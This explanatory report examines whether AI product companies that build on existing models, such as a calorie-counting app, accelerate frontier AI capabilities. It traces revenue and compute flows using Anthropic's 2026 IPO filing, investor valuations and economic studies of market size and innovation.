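# Do companies that build products on existing AI models speed up AI capabilities?

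## What the question asks

An AI product company sells software that relies on existing AI models, and it does not try to advance the state of the art in models. For example, a calorie-counting app sends a user's photograph of a meal to another company's model, gets back an estimate of the foods and their portions, and adds the result to the day's total. The app's makers may never do any AI research. A company that trains models at or near the best current level of ability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a frontier developer. Thousands of product companies buy from a small number of frontier developers, and the question is whether those purchases lead to stronger models sooner.

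The calorie app comes from a March 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The opening post separated "AI capabilities companies", which advance the state of the art, from "AI product companies", which only use it. On this view, calling a calorie counter an AI company is a bit like calling a cookie delivery business a car company. The post asked how much product companies raise AI capabilities, and whether it is wrong for someone who expects disaster from AI to found one. This report addresses the first question. The second also depends on other things, such as what the founder would do with the money, but answering it requires some idea of the effect on capabilities.

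The post more or less assumed that the effect is positive, since simple economics suggests that, all else being equal, more companies using models will mean better models. It did not settle how large the effect is. One reply held that companies which only commercialise existing models do not meaningfully raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. In *All of Jay Bailey's Comments + Replies*, a collection of one user's posts on the same forum, Bailey says nearly the same to someone considering a job, writing that a person who only commercialises available technology makes a contribution to existential risk that is "negligible at best". He allows that such a person might add very slightly to the hype around generative AI, but thinks the hype is well under way regardless. In another exchange he makes an exception for state-of-the-art work on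 frontier models and, "maybe", on agent scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps.

Other people think that any AI startup brings powerful AI nearer, because every startup draws investment into the field. A participant in the forum thread *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* reports hearing this argument and asks for more clarity on it. In the most prominent reply, a user called habryka says that only a very small set of startups are harmful, usually those that bet on creating very powerful AI or on using AI to speed up AI research. According to habryka, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno are good for the world, but companies like these might also drive investment into AI, which might make them harmful on balance.

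These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bailey's exception for scaffolds concerns what people learn about building capable systems, while the investment argument concerns money. A calorie app can teach nobody anything about building models and still give developers a little more money to spend.

### The supply chain and the inputs to stronger models

The end user pays for the app, perhaps through a monthly subscription, and the product company spends part of that income on model calls. Its software sends the photograph and some written instructions (list the foods, estimate the weight of each) through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. The model vendor, meaning whoever sells access to the model, usually bills by the token, a small unit of text or code that a model reads or writes. Longer instructions therefore cost more, and a product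 that calls the model fifty times to finish one job costs far more to run than one that calls it once.

The vendor may be the developer or a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that resells access to the developer's model and splits the payment with the developer. Running the model to answer users' requests is called serving or inference. It takes chips, data centres and electricity, together known as "compute", which developers also need to train models. Part of the user's subscription therefore goes to chip designers such as Nvidia, data centre owners and power suppliers. The developer can spend what it keeps on its next model.

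Product companies pass information as well as money to model developers. Developers can learn what people want models to do from requests and from complaints about failures. Investors fund both kinds of company, and they can treat product companies' sales as evidence about developers' prospects.

Some companies both develop AI models and sell products built on them. Anthropic trains its models for use in its own coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI does the same for its tool, Codex. Goedecke, writing about the prospects of independent chatbot products, points out that AI developers have the newest models before any outside company does and can build the software around a model at the same time as the model. This report still counts a developer that sells such products as a frontier developer, which affects how to interpret the evidence. For example, carado, a forum user worried about AI risk,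 faults OpenAI less for building its GPT models than for turning them into a product and setting off a public frenzy, and thinks the world would otherwise have had more time to make AI safe. If carado is right, products can speed up AI a good deal. But the company that trained the model released this product under its own name, and a calorie app that appears years later is a very different case.

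A company can also hold something of value to its model vendor without meaning to do any research. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Drew Breunig on the first generation of products, often called "AI wrapper" apps because they are little more than a layer around a model's API. Small teams of engineers built them quickly and took on the easy problems. By April 2025, Breunig was seeing teams of experts in a particular field hire a programmer or two and supply the prompts, labelled data and evaluations themselves. None of this is frontier research, but model developers can also use labelled data and evaluations to improve their models.

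Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, names four drivers of AI progress: more parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training), better algorithms, better data, and a form of reinforcement learning in which the model practises on tasks whose results a program can check. This is one forum user's list, but it is not an unusual one. In terms of what a company can buy or hire, building a stronger model therefore takes compute, researchers, algorithms and data. Larger models and longer practice both need compute, and researchers find the algorithms and design the practice tasks.

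A product company can affect each of these, and its net effect combines increases and decreases. Its payments can help a developer buy compute, but its requests occupy chips that the developer might have used for training. It can give the developer useful data. It can also hire a researcher who would otherwise have worked at a frontier developer, which by itself slows the frontier down.

### Acceleration

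In this report, a company speeds up AI capabilities if it makes a given capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would. One such capability is fixing a bug in a large program without help in nine attempts out of ten. If an AI system would first reach that standard on date *T*₀ without the company (or the whole sector) and on date *T*₁ with it, the acceleration is *T*₀ − *T*₁, in days. A negative value means a delay.

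The definition leaves out much of what people loosely call progress. If the calorie app makes an existing model pleasant to use and a million people start using the app, no date has moved. But "system" has to include more than the bare model. GPT-3 was hard to steer towards useful work until OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, and a good scaffold can likewise get a model to finish tasks that it fails on its own. A product company that invents such a scaffold may move a date without the developer's help, which is presumably why Bailey hesitates over scaffolds.

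Companies that build on AI models could speed up progress in some skills without speeding up AI progress overall. Suppose companies that make coding tools become a model developer's best customers, and the developer moves researchers from translation to programming. Its models would then get good at coding sooner and at translation later, while average progress might not change. This shift could still matter more than a general speed-up, because programming is a large part of AI research and a model that programs well can help build its successor.

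### The whole sector and one more company

Most of the confusion about the size of the effect comes from treating the effect of all product companies and the effect of adding one as the same thing. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 product companies of equal size together bring a certain capability forward by a year. The average share per company is 365 days divided by 10,000, or about 53 minutes. It would then be true both that product companies greatly accelerate AI and that founding one makes almost no difference.

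A founder needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference one more company makes when the rest already exist. It is smaller than the average if each new company adds less than the one before. For instance, if acceleration grows with the square root of the number of companies, the ten-thousandth company adds about 26 minutes, half the average.

Marginal effects can even be close to zero while the total is large. Suppose either of two calorie apps could serve all the customers in a market. If one disappeared, its users would move to the other, which sends the same photographs to the same vendor. If both disappeared, the vendor would lose that business. Each founder can therefore truthfully say "it would have happened without me", even though the two apps together have an effect. An estimate for one company therefore needs its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens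 if the founders go ahead and what would have happened if they had not, including whether they or their rivals would have ended up working at a frontier developer instead.

Companies also differ enormously in size. Dividing the invented year of acceleration in proportion to each company's spending on models gives about 32 seconds to a company with a millionth of the sector's spending and about 18 days to one with 5%. These figures don't estimate the true values, because the total is assumed and they don't allow for customers who would have gone elsewhere. But they show that "an AI product company" is too broad a category to have a single answer.

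### What would count as meaningful

How large an effect should count as a speedup is partly a matter of choice. In 2022 forum users were already disputing whether a single startup could make advanced AI arrive weeks sooner, and nobody could directly observe even an effect of that size. One way to make the size of an effect meaningful is to count the time it takes away from people trying to make AI safe. If 1,000 people do that work, advanced AI arriving a day sooner takes away 1,000 person-days, or about 2.7 years of one researcher's time. Arriving an hour sooner takes away about six weeks. The figure of 1,000 is an assumption and not every researcher-day is equally useful, but a founder could weigh this loss against, say, a donation.

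On that basis, an acceleration of a day or more is meaningful for a single company, and one of less than an hour is negligible. Reasonable people could disagree about anything in between. The threshold for the whole sector should be higher, at around a month, because a few days would hardly change what any government or developer could do to prepare.

Even if human extinction is at stake, multiplying a shift of a few seconds by everyone alive is no reason to single out that shift, because the same multiplication enlarges every other small consequence of founding the company, including the good ones.

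Three companies can serve as test cases. The calorie app speeds up AI capabilities the least. It buys a modest number of tokens for a task that existing models already do acceptably, it discovers nothing about how to build models, and no developer would plan a new model around it. It can still add a little to vendors' income and investors' enthusiasm, but one of these effects would have to be surprisingly strong to speed up AI progress by even an hour.

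A large coding tool is harder to classify. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, one commenter lists Cursor and Replit, two products for writing software with AI, as "neutral / debatable" alongside Midjourney and Suno, reasoning that they apply AI to a specific problem without raising capabilities in general. The grouping is odd because Midjourney and Suno train their own models, and software is not a specific problem in the way that album art is. A big coding tool can spend enough for a model vendor to notice, its users can tell the vendor a lot about where models fail, and some of those users may be building AI themselves. Such a tool could conceivably speed up AI capabilities by days, at least before subtracting the business that programmers would have taken to a rival tool.

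The last case is a company that post-trains its own model, meaning it trains an existing model further to suit a task. It often starts with an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with enough hardware run it. Such a company may pay frontier developers little or nothing, so it could rank below the calorie app on spending. Its effect depends on what it learns. A company that trains a model to recognise food more accurately, using a method that works for nothing else, is still a product company with a negligible effect on the frontier. But if it finds a better way to train models in general and frontier developers adopt it, the company has started to do the work of a capabilities company, whatever it sells, and its effect could exceed that of a coding tool many times its size.

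## Where the money paid to a model vendor goes

Payment is the easiest link to trace between a product company and a frontier developer. For years, outsiders had to use leaks to estimate how much of a customer's payment went on running the model and how much was left for research. Much better evidence became available on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's accounts are useful here because the company makes the Claude models and earns most of its revenue by charging for use. An amendment on 2 November added the results for July to September. The 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), but Anthropic is legally answerable to investors for them.

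### One dollar through Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic reports the cost of running Claude for paying customers as its "cost of revenue". It reports research and development separately, and that spending is mostly compute for training and experiments plus the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud resellers take. This breakdown comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which also estimates how much compute went to research.

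| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | Filing |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | Filing |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | Filing, as Tom's Hardware reports it |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | Estimate |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | Estimate |
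| Revenue remaining after serving | $0.14bn (12%) | $13.91bn (85%) | Arithmetic |
| Revenue remaining after serving, partner fees and marketing | $0.02bn (2%) | about $10.7bn (66%) | Arithmetic from rounded percentages |
| Operating loss | $2.14bn | $0.69bn | Filing |

The research figure is what remains of total compute spending after subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free access could have cost. For 2026, that is 8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = $5.93bn. The true figure could be higher, because the cost of revenue can include things other than compute and free access may have cost less than the maximum. The $5.93bn also includes internal use, which is hard to separate from research because, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September.

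Revenue and total compute spending are the firmest numbers. An earlier article, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, gives them from the filing as $16,286 million and $8,945 million. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* has the same compute totals and operating losses for both years. The serving cost depends on Tom's Hardware's reading, but it is consistent with an older estimate made with a different method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used press reports to estimate Anthropic's serving costs for all of 2025 at $2.7bn. Subtracting the first half's $1.02bn leaves about $1.7bn for the second half, on revenue of $3.4bn. Anthropic would then have kept 12% of revenue after serving costs in early 2025, about half in late 2025 and 85% in early 2026, a steep but believable rise.

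In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs therefore came to roughly $1.04 for each dollar customers paid, an operating loss of 4 cents. About 15 cents went on running Claude for paying customers, 19 cents on partner fees, sales and marketing, and at most 4 cents on free access. About 36 cents bought compute for training, research and internal use. By subtraction, about 30 cents went on everything else, including researchers' pay and administration. About 14 cents of the $1.04 was share-based pay and donation charges, which used no cash.

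The average doesn't show the difference between customers who buy direct and those who buy through a reseller. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report on an earlier confidential draft, says that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or $2.16bn, went through Amazon and Google. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Anthropic counts the fees as a cost, so its revenue figure includes money it doesn't keep. The fees can still support AI development elsewhere, since Google trains its own frontier models and both resellers sell Anthropic the compute it trains on.

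Anthropic spent a larger share of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. Sacra, a research firm, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company had revenue of $16.96bn and spent $9.86bn on compute and infrastructure. That is 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. About half of the compute bill, $5.0bn, was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Sacra warns that total compute spending doesn't establish the margin on serving customers, because it includes research. The total does set a lower limit on that margin, since 42 cents of each dollar would have remained even if Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers.

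### When customers began to cover the cost of research

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent slightly more on research compute than it earned in revenue. Serving its models to customers used up most of that revenue, leaving $0.14bn, enough to cover about 12% of the research compute. Investors paid for nearly all the rest. The claim that customers' payments were negligible beside investors' money was therefore close to true of Anthropic at the time.

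A year later, revenue after serving costs was 2.3 times the research compute bill, or 1.8 times after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, puts cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9bn. He concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money", since it still holds most of what investors gave it. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, but Nolan notes that it remained profitable before share-based pay and donations, and Sacra gives operating cash flow of $6.6bn for the first nine months.

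So the older claim is now false of Anthropic's customers as a group, though it can still be true of a single calorie app, because the app's payments are tiny no matter how the vendor spends them.

It is harder to tell whether extra revenue causes extra research. A company with far more cash than it is spending might save the extra revenue, especially if it cannot find chips to buy. There is some evidence of a shortage of computing capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic needed, partly because they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

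But revenue affects how much computing capacity a developer is willing to order for later years, and Anthropic has strong reasons to spend on research. Mowshowitz interprets its core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this is unlikely to hold on to its customers' money for long. Most of the surplus probably ends up supporting research or the compute for it, but with a delay and not dollar for dollar.

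OpenAI's accounts don't yet show the same change. The journalist Ed Zitron made public an audited statement for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists revenue of $13.07bn and costs of $34bn, so customers covered about 38 cents of each dollar that OpenAI spent. Anthropic's figure for the whole of 2025 was similar, at 36 cents, with a $1.5bn legal settlement counted among the costs. OpenAI may have moved in the same direction in 2026, but it has not published accounts that would confirm this.

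### How much of the revenue comes from product companies

A vendor's customers include product companies, firms that use AI for their own work, and individual consumers. Only the first group is relevant to the question. Anthropic does not report that group's spending separately, so the published figures can only narrow the range of possible amounts.

Usage charges brought in $26.3bn, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Product companies mostly pay by use, so their share of revenue can hardly exceed 79%. It is probably much lower, because Anthropic's enterprise plans also charge by use on top of a fee per seat. A bank whose programmers work with Claude therefore falls into the same category as the coding tool Cursor.

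Customer size does not separate product companies from internal users either. Customers who spent at least $100,000 over twelve months supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The large customers include software startups as well as consultancies and other big employers. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Financial Express reports that over half of the large customers used both the developer platform and at least one of Anthropic's own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% in late 2025. A single customer can therefore be both a product company and an internal user.

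Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months, or some $8.3bn, and none supplied more than 10%. Anthropic did not name the five (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). They are unlikely to be the cloud resellers, because Amazon and Google together handled nearly half of sales in 2025, and at least one of them would probably have passed 10% if Anthropic counted resellers as customers. They could be coding tools, large employers or a mixture. Their share seems to be falling. Sacra puts it at 21% for the third quarter, which implies about 29% for the first half if the same five companies were the largest throughout.

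The big customers were easier to guess in 2025. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* relays a Reuters report from mid-2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came from selling models as a service to other companies, with strong growth in products that generate code. Press reports that year often named two coding products, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, as customers on which Anthropic depended. In July 2025, Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reported that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, relied on Anthropic and had reached a revenue run rate of $500 million, while Anthropic's was $4 billion. If Anysphere had paid all its revenue to Anthropic, it would have supplied about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue. To pay more, it would have had to spend investors' money too. The filing doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor and Copilot are still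 among the top five.

OpenAI depends on this business far less. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*, a Turkish news report from November 2025, puts projected API revenue for the year at $1.8bn for OpenAI and $3.8bn for Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is about 14% of its total revenue, most of which comes from ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic's projection matches the roughly $3.8bn of usage-based revenue that Reuters later found in the confidential draft. API sales made up about a third of the two companies' combined revenue. So even if every API customer had been a product company, most of the two developers' income in 2025 would have come from consumers and firms using AI internally.

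A reasonable estimate is that product companies supply 20% to 50% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. They would supply about 20% if they made up most of the top five and little of the rest. At 50%, they would account for nearly two-thirds of usage charges, which seems unlikely when so many large customers use Anthropic's own applications. On revenue of about $35bn over the twelve months to September, the range is $7bn to $18bn, and even the low figure exceeds Anthropic's total revenue for 2025.

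New customers supplied less than half of Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic reports that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, while its revenue over twelve months rose about thirteenfold. If the first figure covers all customers, those who were already buying a year earlier supplied about 70% of the later revenue. Many of them were growing companies, so founding a company may still add to a vendor's revenue.

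### Customers and training runs use the same chips

Customers pay the vendor, but their requests also occupy its chips. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its available compute, but it does not disclose how it divides the chips between customers and research when both need more.

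Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had turned away every paying customer and used those chips for research, it could have done about 40% more research computing. In the first half of 2025, the gain would have been about 85%. Over a few months, then, serving customers did take computing away from Anthropic's next model, although without their revenue the company would soon have struggled to pay for the chips.

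However, one more product company does not necessarily take chips from research. If the vendor limits how much customers can use, the new company's requests may displace another customer's and leave training unaffected. The vendor can also rent extra chips at short notice. Anthropic did this on a large scale in the third quarter, when its total compute costs rose by about $4.3bn and its revenue rose by $5.4bn, or about 80 cents of extra compute for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that compute surely went to research, but serving an additional customer could still cost far more per dollar of revenue than the average of 15 cents.

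New capacity eventually reverses the effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Because that capacity did not vary with current demand, extra demand today mainly affects what Anthropic can order for next year and after. Once the chips arrive, Anthropic can use some to serve customers and the rest to train models.

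Suppose a new customer pays $100 a year and its requests use $15 of compute a year, all taken from research. If new chips take 18 months to arrive, research loses about $22 of compute in the meantime. The new chips then replace the ones the customer is using and also add to research at Anthropic's average rate of $36 per $100 of revenue. This makes up the loss in another seven months, a little over two years after the customer arrived. If the chips take only 12 months, making up the loss takes about 17 months in total. It is pessimistic to assume that all the customer's compute comes out of research. The later gain may be overstated, though, since a developer might not spend extra revenue in the same proportions as the rest.

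Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's serving costs rose 2.3-fold and its research compute rose about fivefold, so growing sales did not displace research. But this is weak evidence that customers caused the increase in research compute. Anthropic had to order much of the capacity for early 2026 when sales left almost nothing after serving costs, so it relied on investors and expected revenue. Customers' payments then helped cover the bills as the capacity came into use.

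### When vendors sell below cost

All of this assumes that customers pay more than it costs to serve them, which apparently wasn't true for Anthropic in 2024. DonanımHaber gives a gross margin of minus 94% for that year, so Anthropic spent $1.94 on serving for each dollar of sales. On revenue of $386 million, that is a shortfall of about $360 million. The margin is a press estimate and may define costs differently from the filing, but it was probably negative, because Anthropic kept only 12% of its revenue after serving costs in early 2025.

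When a vendor spends more to serve customers than they pay, an extra customer reduces the money available for research. A startup that spent $1 million on Claude in 2024 would, on average, have cost Anthropic $1.94 million to serve, and investors would have had to supply the other $940,000. The startup would also have taken up chips that could have been used for research, so the immediate effect of its spending would have been to slow Anthropic down.

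A vendor may sell below cost because it expects prices to hold while serving gets cheaper, or because it wants to show investors that people will use its models. If investors respond by putting in more than the vendor loses, these sales can still speed up research, and the direct payment is a misleading measure of their total effect.

Vendors still make some sales below cost. Even a vendor with a healthy overall profit can lose money on a heavy user who pays a flat monthly subscription, or on a large customer with a deep discount. Vendors are less likely to lose money on an ordinary product company that pays list price by the token. The 85% that Anthropic kept after serving costs in early 2026 leaves a lot of room before an average customer becomes unprofitable.

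### A startup that spends $1 million a year

Suppose the calorie app uses Sonnet 5.5, a Claude model for which Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each photograph and its instructions take 1,500 tokens and the answer takes 300 (both invented figures), analyzing one meal costs 0.6 cents. At that price, $1 million a year pays to analyze about 167 million meals, enough for about 150,000 people to photograph three meals a day. A simple product would therefore need a lot of use to spend $1 million a year. More than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers spend at least that much, and the app would supply about 1/35,000 of Anthropic's annual revenue.

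The table divides the payment using Anthropic's average costs for the first half of 2026. It uses the 2025 rate of 16% for the reseller's fee. Other sales and marketing costs come to about 12% of revenue, assuming reseller fees were the same share of total revenue as in 2025.

| | Direct from Anthropic | Through a cloud reseller |
|---|---|---|
| The startup pays | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reseller's fee | $0 | $160,000 |
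| Running the model | $146,000 | $146,000 |
| Other sales and marketing | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Available for research and other costs | $734,000 | $574,000 |

Anthropic may spend almost nothing on marketing to a small startup that signs up on a website, in which case the amounts available rise to $854,000 from a direct customer and $694,000 from a reseller's customer. The amounts fall if Anthropic has to rent chips short-term for the extra requests. Assuming those requests cost three times the average to serve, the direct customer would leave $442,000 and the reseller's customer $282,000.

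In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use equalled about 55% of the money left after serving, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, the startup's $1 million would fund about $405,000 of research compute a year if the startup bought directly, or $317,000 if it bought through a reseller. With the more expensive short-term chips, the figures would be about $245,000 and $155,000.

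## How a growing market for applications draws in capital

The $1 million a year that the calorie app pays Anthropic also adds to Anthropic's reported revenue, and investors use reported revenue to estimate a developer's future profit. If higher sales let the developer raise more capital and it spends that money on compute, a dollar of sales can add more than a dollar to research.

People worried about AI have made this argument about paying for ChatGPT. A $20 subscription adds almost nothing to OpenAI's funds. But training costs so much that investors have to believe people will pay for the results, and they would lose interest if everyone used the free version. On this view, each subscriber adds slightly to the evidence that models can make money.

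That fraction describes revenue fairly, since each customer's dollar adds the same amount to the total, but investors learn more from the first customers than from later ones. When the first coding tools found paying users, investors learned that programmers would pay for code written by a model. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year by the end of September 2026, and an investor would learn almost nothing from one more.

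An extra $1 million in revenue can affect investment even though no investor will notice it among tens of billions. Suppose investors react only when annual revenue passes another whole billion. The extra $1 million then has about one chance in a thousand of pushing it past the next billion, and if it does, investors react as if revenue had grown by a full billion. On average, the effect is the same as if they had responded to every dollar.

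### What investors paid for Anthropic's revenue

Investors set a developer's valuation when they buy shares in it. If they pay $7 for 7% of the developer, its valuation is $100, but only $7 has changed hands. Dividing the valuation by the run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) gives the multiple, which is the valuation per dollar of annual sales.

The table compares three times Anthropic raised money. The September 2025 figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic valued at $183 billion after $13 billion fundraise led by ICONIQ* (2025), and the May 2026 figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that $79.4bn of the $81.3bn went to the company and the rest to shareholders who sold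 their shares. Anthropic raised another $26bn by selling shares privately to business partners.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate | just over $5bn | $47bn | $81bn |
| Valuation | $183bn | $965bn | about $1.5tn |
| Valuation per dollar of run rate | $37 | $21 | $19 |
| Cash raised by the company, before fees | $13bn | $65bn | $105bn |
| Share of the company sold | 7.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
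| Cash raised per dollar of run rate | $2.60 | $1.38 | $1.30 |

The last valuation includes employees' stock options and restricted shares, as valuations in private rounds usually do. Without them it was about $1.1tn.

The multiple roughly halved as Anthropic grew, but the company sold about 7% of itself in each fundraising, so the cash it raised grew with its valuation. Three fundraisings are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a developer with higher sales raises more money. The amounts are also large, with investors supplying $1.30 for each dollar of run rate in November.

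A multiple of 19 makes sense only if sales keep growing. Suppose Anthropic eventually keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit and its shareholders want a return of 10% a year (both figures are invented). The current run rate would then produce about $20bn of profit a year, which would justify a valuation of about $200bn. To justify $1.5tn without further growth, Anthropic would need $150bn of profit a year on $600bn of revenue. Investors in November were therefore paying mostly for expected growth in revenue, and current sales matter to them mainly as evidence of how large future revenue will be.

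Developers present their sales to investors in this way. OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had accelerated and that its run rate had reached $50bn, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But the figures in the table don't show how much of the capital depended on sales, because Anthropic's models also improved greatly over those fourteen months. Better models raise both current sales and investors' hopes, so the table would look much the same if investors had cared only about the models.

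Some investors had other reasons to buy. The private buyers in November were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They supplied about a quarter of the new capital. All of them sell computing capacity or make chips for it, so they can expect some of Anthropic's spending to come back to them as revenue. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, similarly received close to half of the $34bn that OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A chipmaker may reasonably finance a developer with disappointing sales, as long as the developer keeps buying chips.

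### From capital to compute

A higher valuation does not itself give a company cash to buy chips. For example, Anthropic had a net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3bn of that was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes gained value as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the charge reflects Anthropic's rising value, not cash it has spent.

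Cash raised is more useful to a developer than valuation, but it can also go unspent. Anthropic had raised $141.1bn since its founding and held $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments on 30 June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its bill for compute and infrastructure over the first nine months of the year was only $18.8bn. By mid-2026, then, most of the capital investors had supplied had not yet paid for any compute.

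Having $130bn in the bank probably helped Anthropic order compute. On 10 November the company disclosed $900.9bn of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Chip suppliers and data centre owners want to know that a customer will be able to pay before they sign a contract running for many years. Anthropic's suppliers haven't published their reasons, so the link is an inference.

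Published totals for these commitments vary because they include different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes a total of $542bn to $567bn from the October filing and separately describes $125.2bn of rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) repeats an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518bn over a decade. The later, larger totals therefore aren't evidence that Anthropic nearly doubled its orders in the autumn.

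Anthropic has ordered compute for much higher sales than it has now. Of the $900.9bn total, $70.7bn falls due in the year to September 2027. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, and at that ratio $70.7bn of compute would go with $122bn of revenue. Its revenue run rate at the end of October was $81bn. To recoup the spending over the whole life of the contracts, Anthropic would need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

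Once Anthropic has signed such contracts, a year of disappointing sales does little to reduce what it has to pay. Reuters found that about 80% of the $518bn was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

### How strongly research responds to a market

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled this relationship in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995) for technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, that spread through many industries and keep improving. In their model, one firm supplies the technology and decides how much to improve it, while firms in other industries decide how much to invest in applications. Each side's investment raises the return on the other's. For example, a better chip makes new electronic products more worthwhile to design, and more products increase the demand for chips, which makes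 chips more worthwhile to improve.

An invented example shows how the two responses combine. Suppose that 10% more investment in applications leads a model developer to improve its models 3% more, and that 10% better models lead application companies to invest 5% more. If application investment first rises by 10% for an outside reason, the developer's 3% response leads application companies to invest another 1.5%, which leads the developer to add about 0.5%, and so on in quickly shrinking rounds. In the end, investment in applications is up by about 11.8% and the improvement in models by about 3.5%. The feedback makes the first increase somewhat larger, but it wouldn't grow without limit unless the responses were much stronger than these.

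Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main conclusion was that developers of a technology and the companies that build on it both invest too little and too late, because neither accounts for the benefit to the other. A founder who thinks only about her own customers overlooks how her product encourages the model developer to invest. The economists considered this underinvestment a loss to society, but someone who fears more powerful AI might welcome it. The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and it concerns profits from sales, with no separate role for investors' beliefs.

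Economists who measure how much a larger market increases innovation have looked mostly at medicines. Good products also create large markets, so a correlation between market size and new products doesn't show which caused the other. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using demographic change. As American baby boomers aged, medicines for young people lost potential buyers and medicines for middle-aged people gained them, for reasons unrelated to laboratory science. Acemoglu and Linn compared these changes with the drugs that regulators approved in each category.

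Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market, measured by the number of people in each age group and their incomes, led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generic copies. Using other data, they found that a 1% larger potential market went with roughly 4% higher actual sales. A 1% increase in sales therefore led to about 1% more new drugs, an elasticity of about 1.

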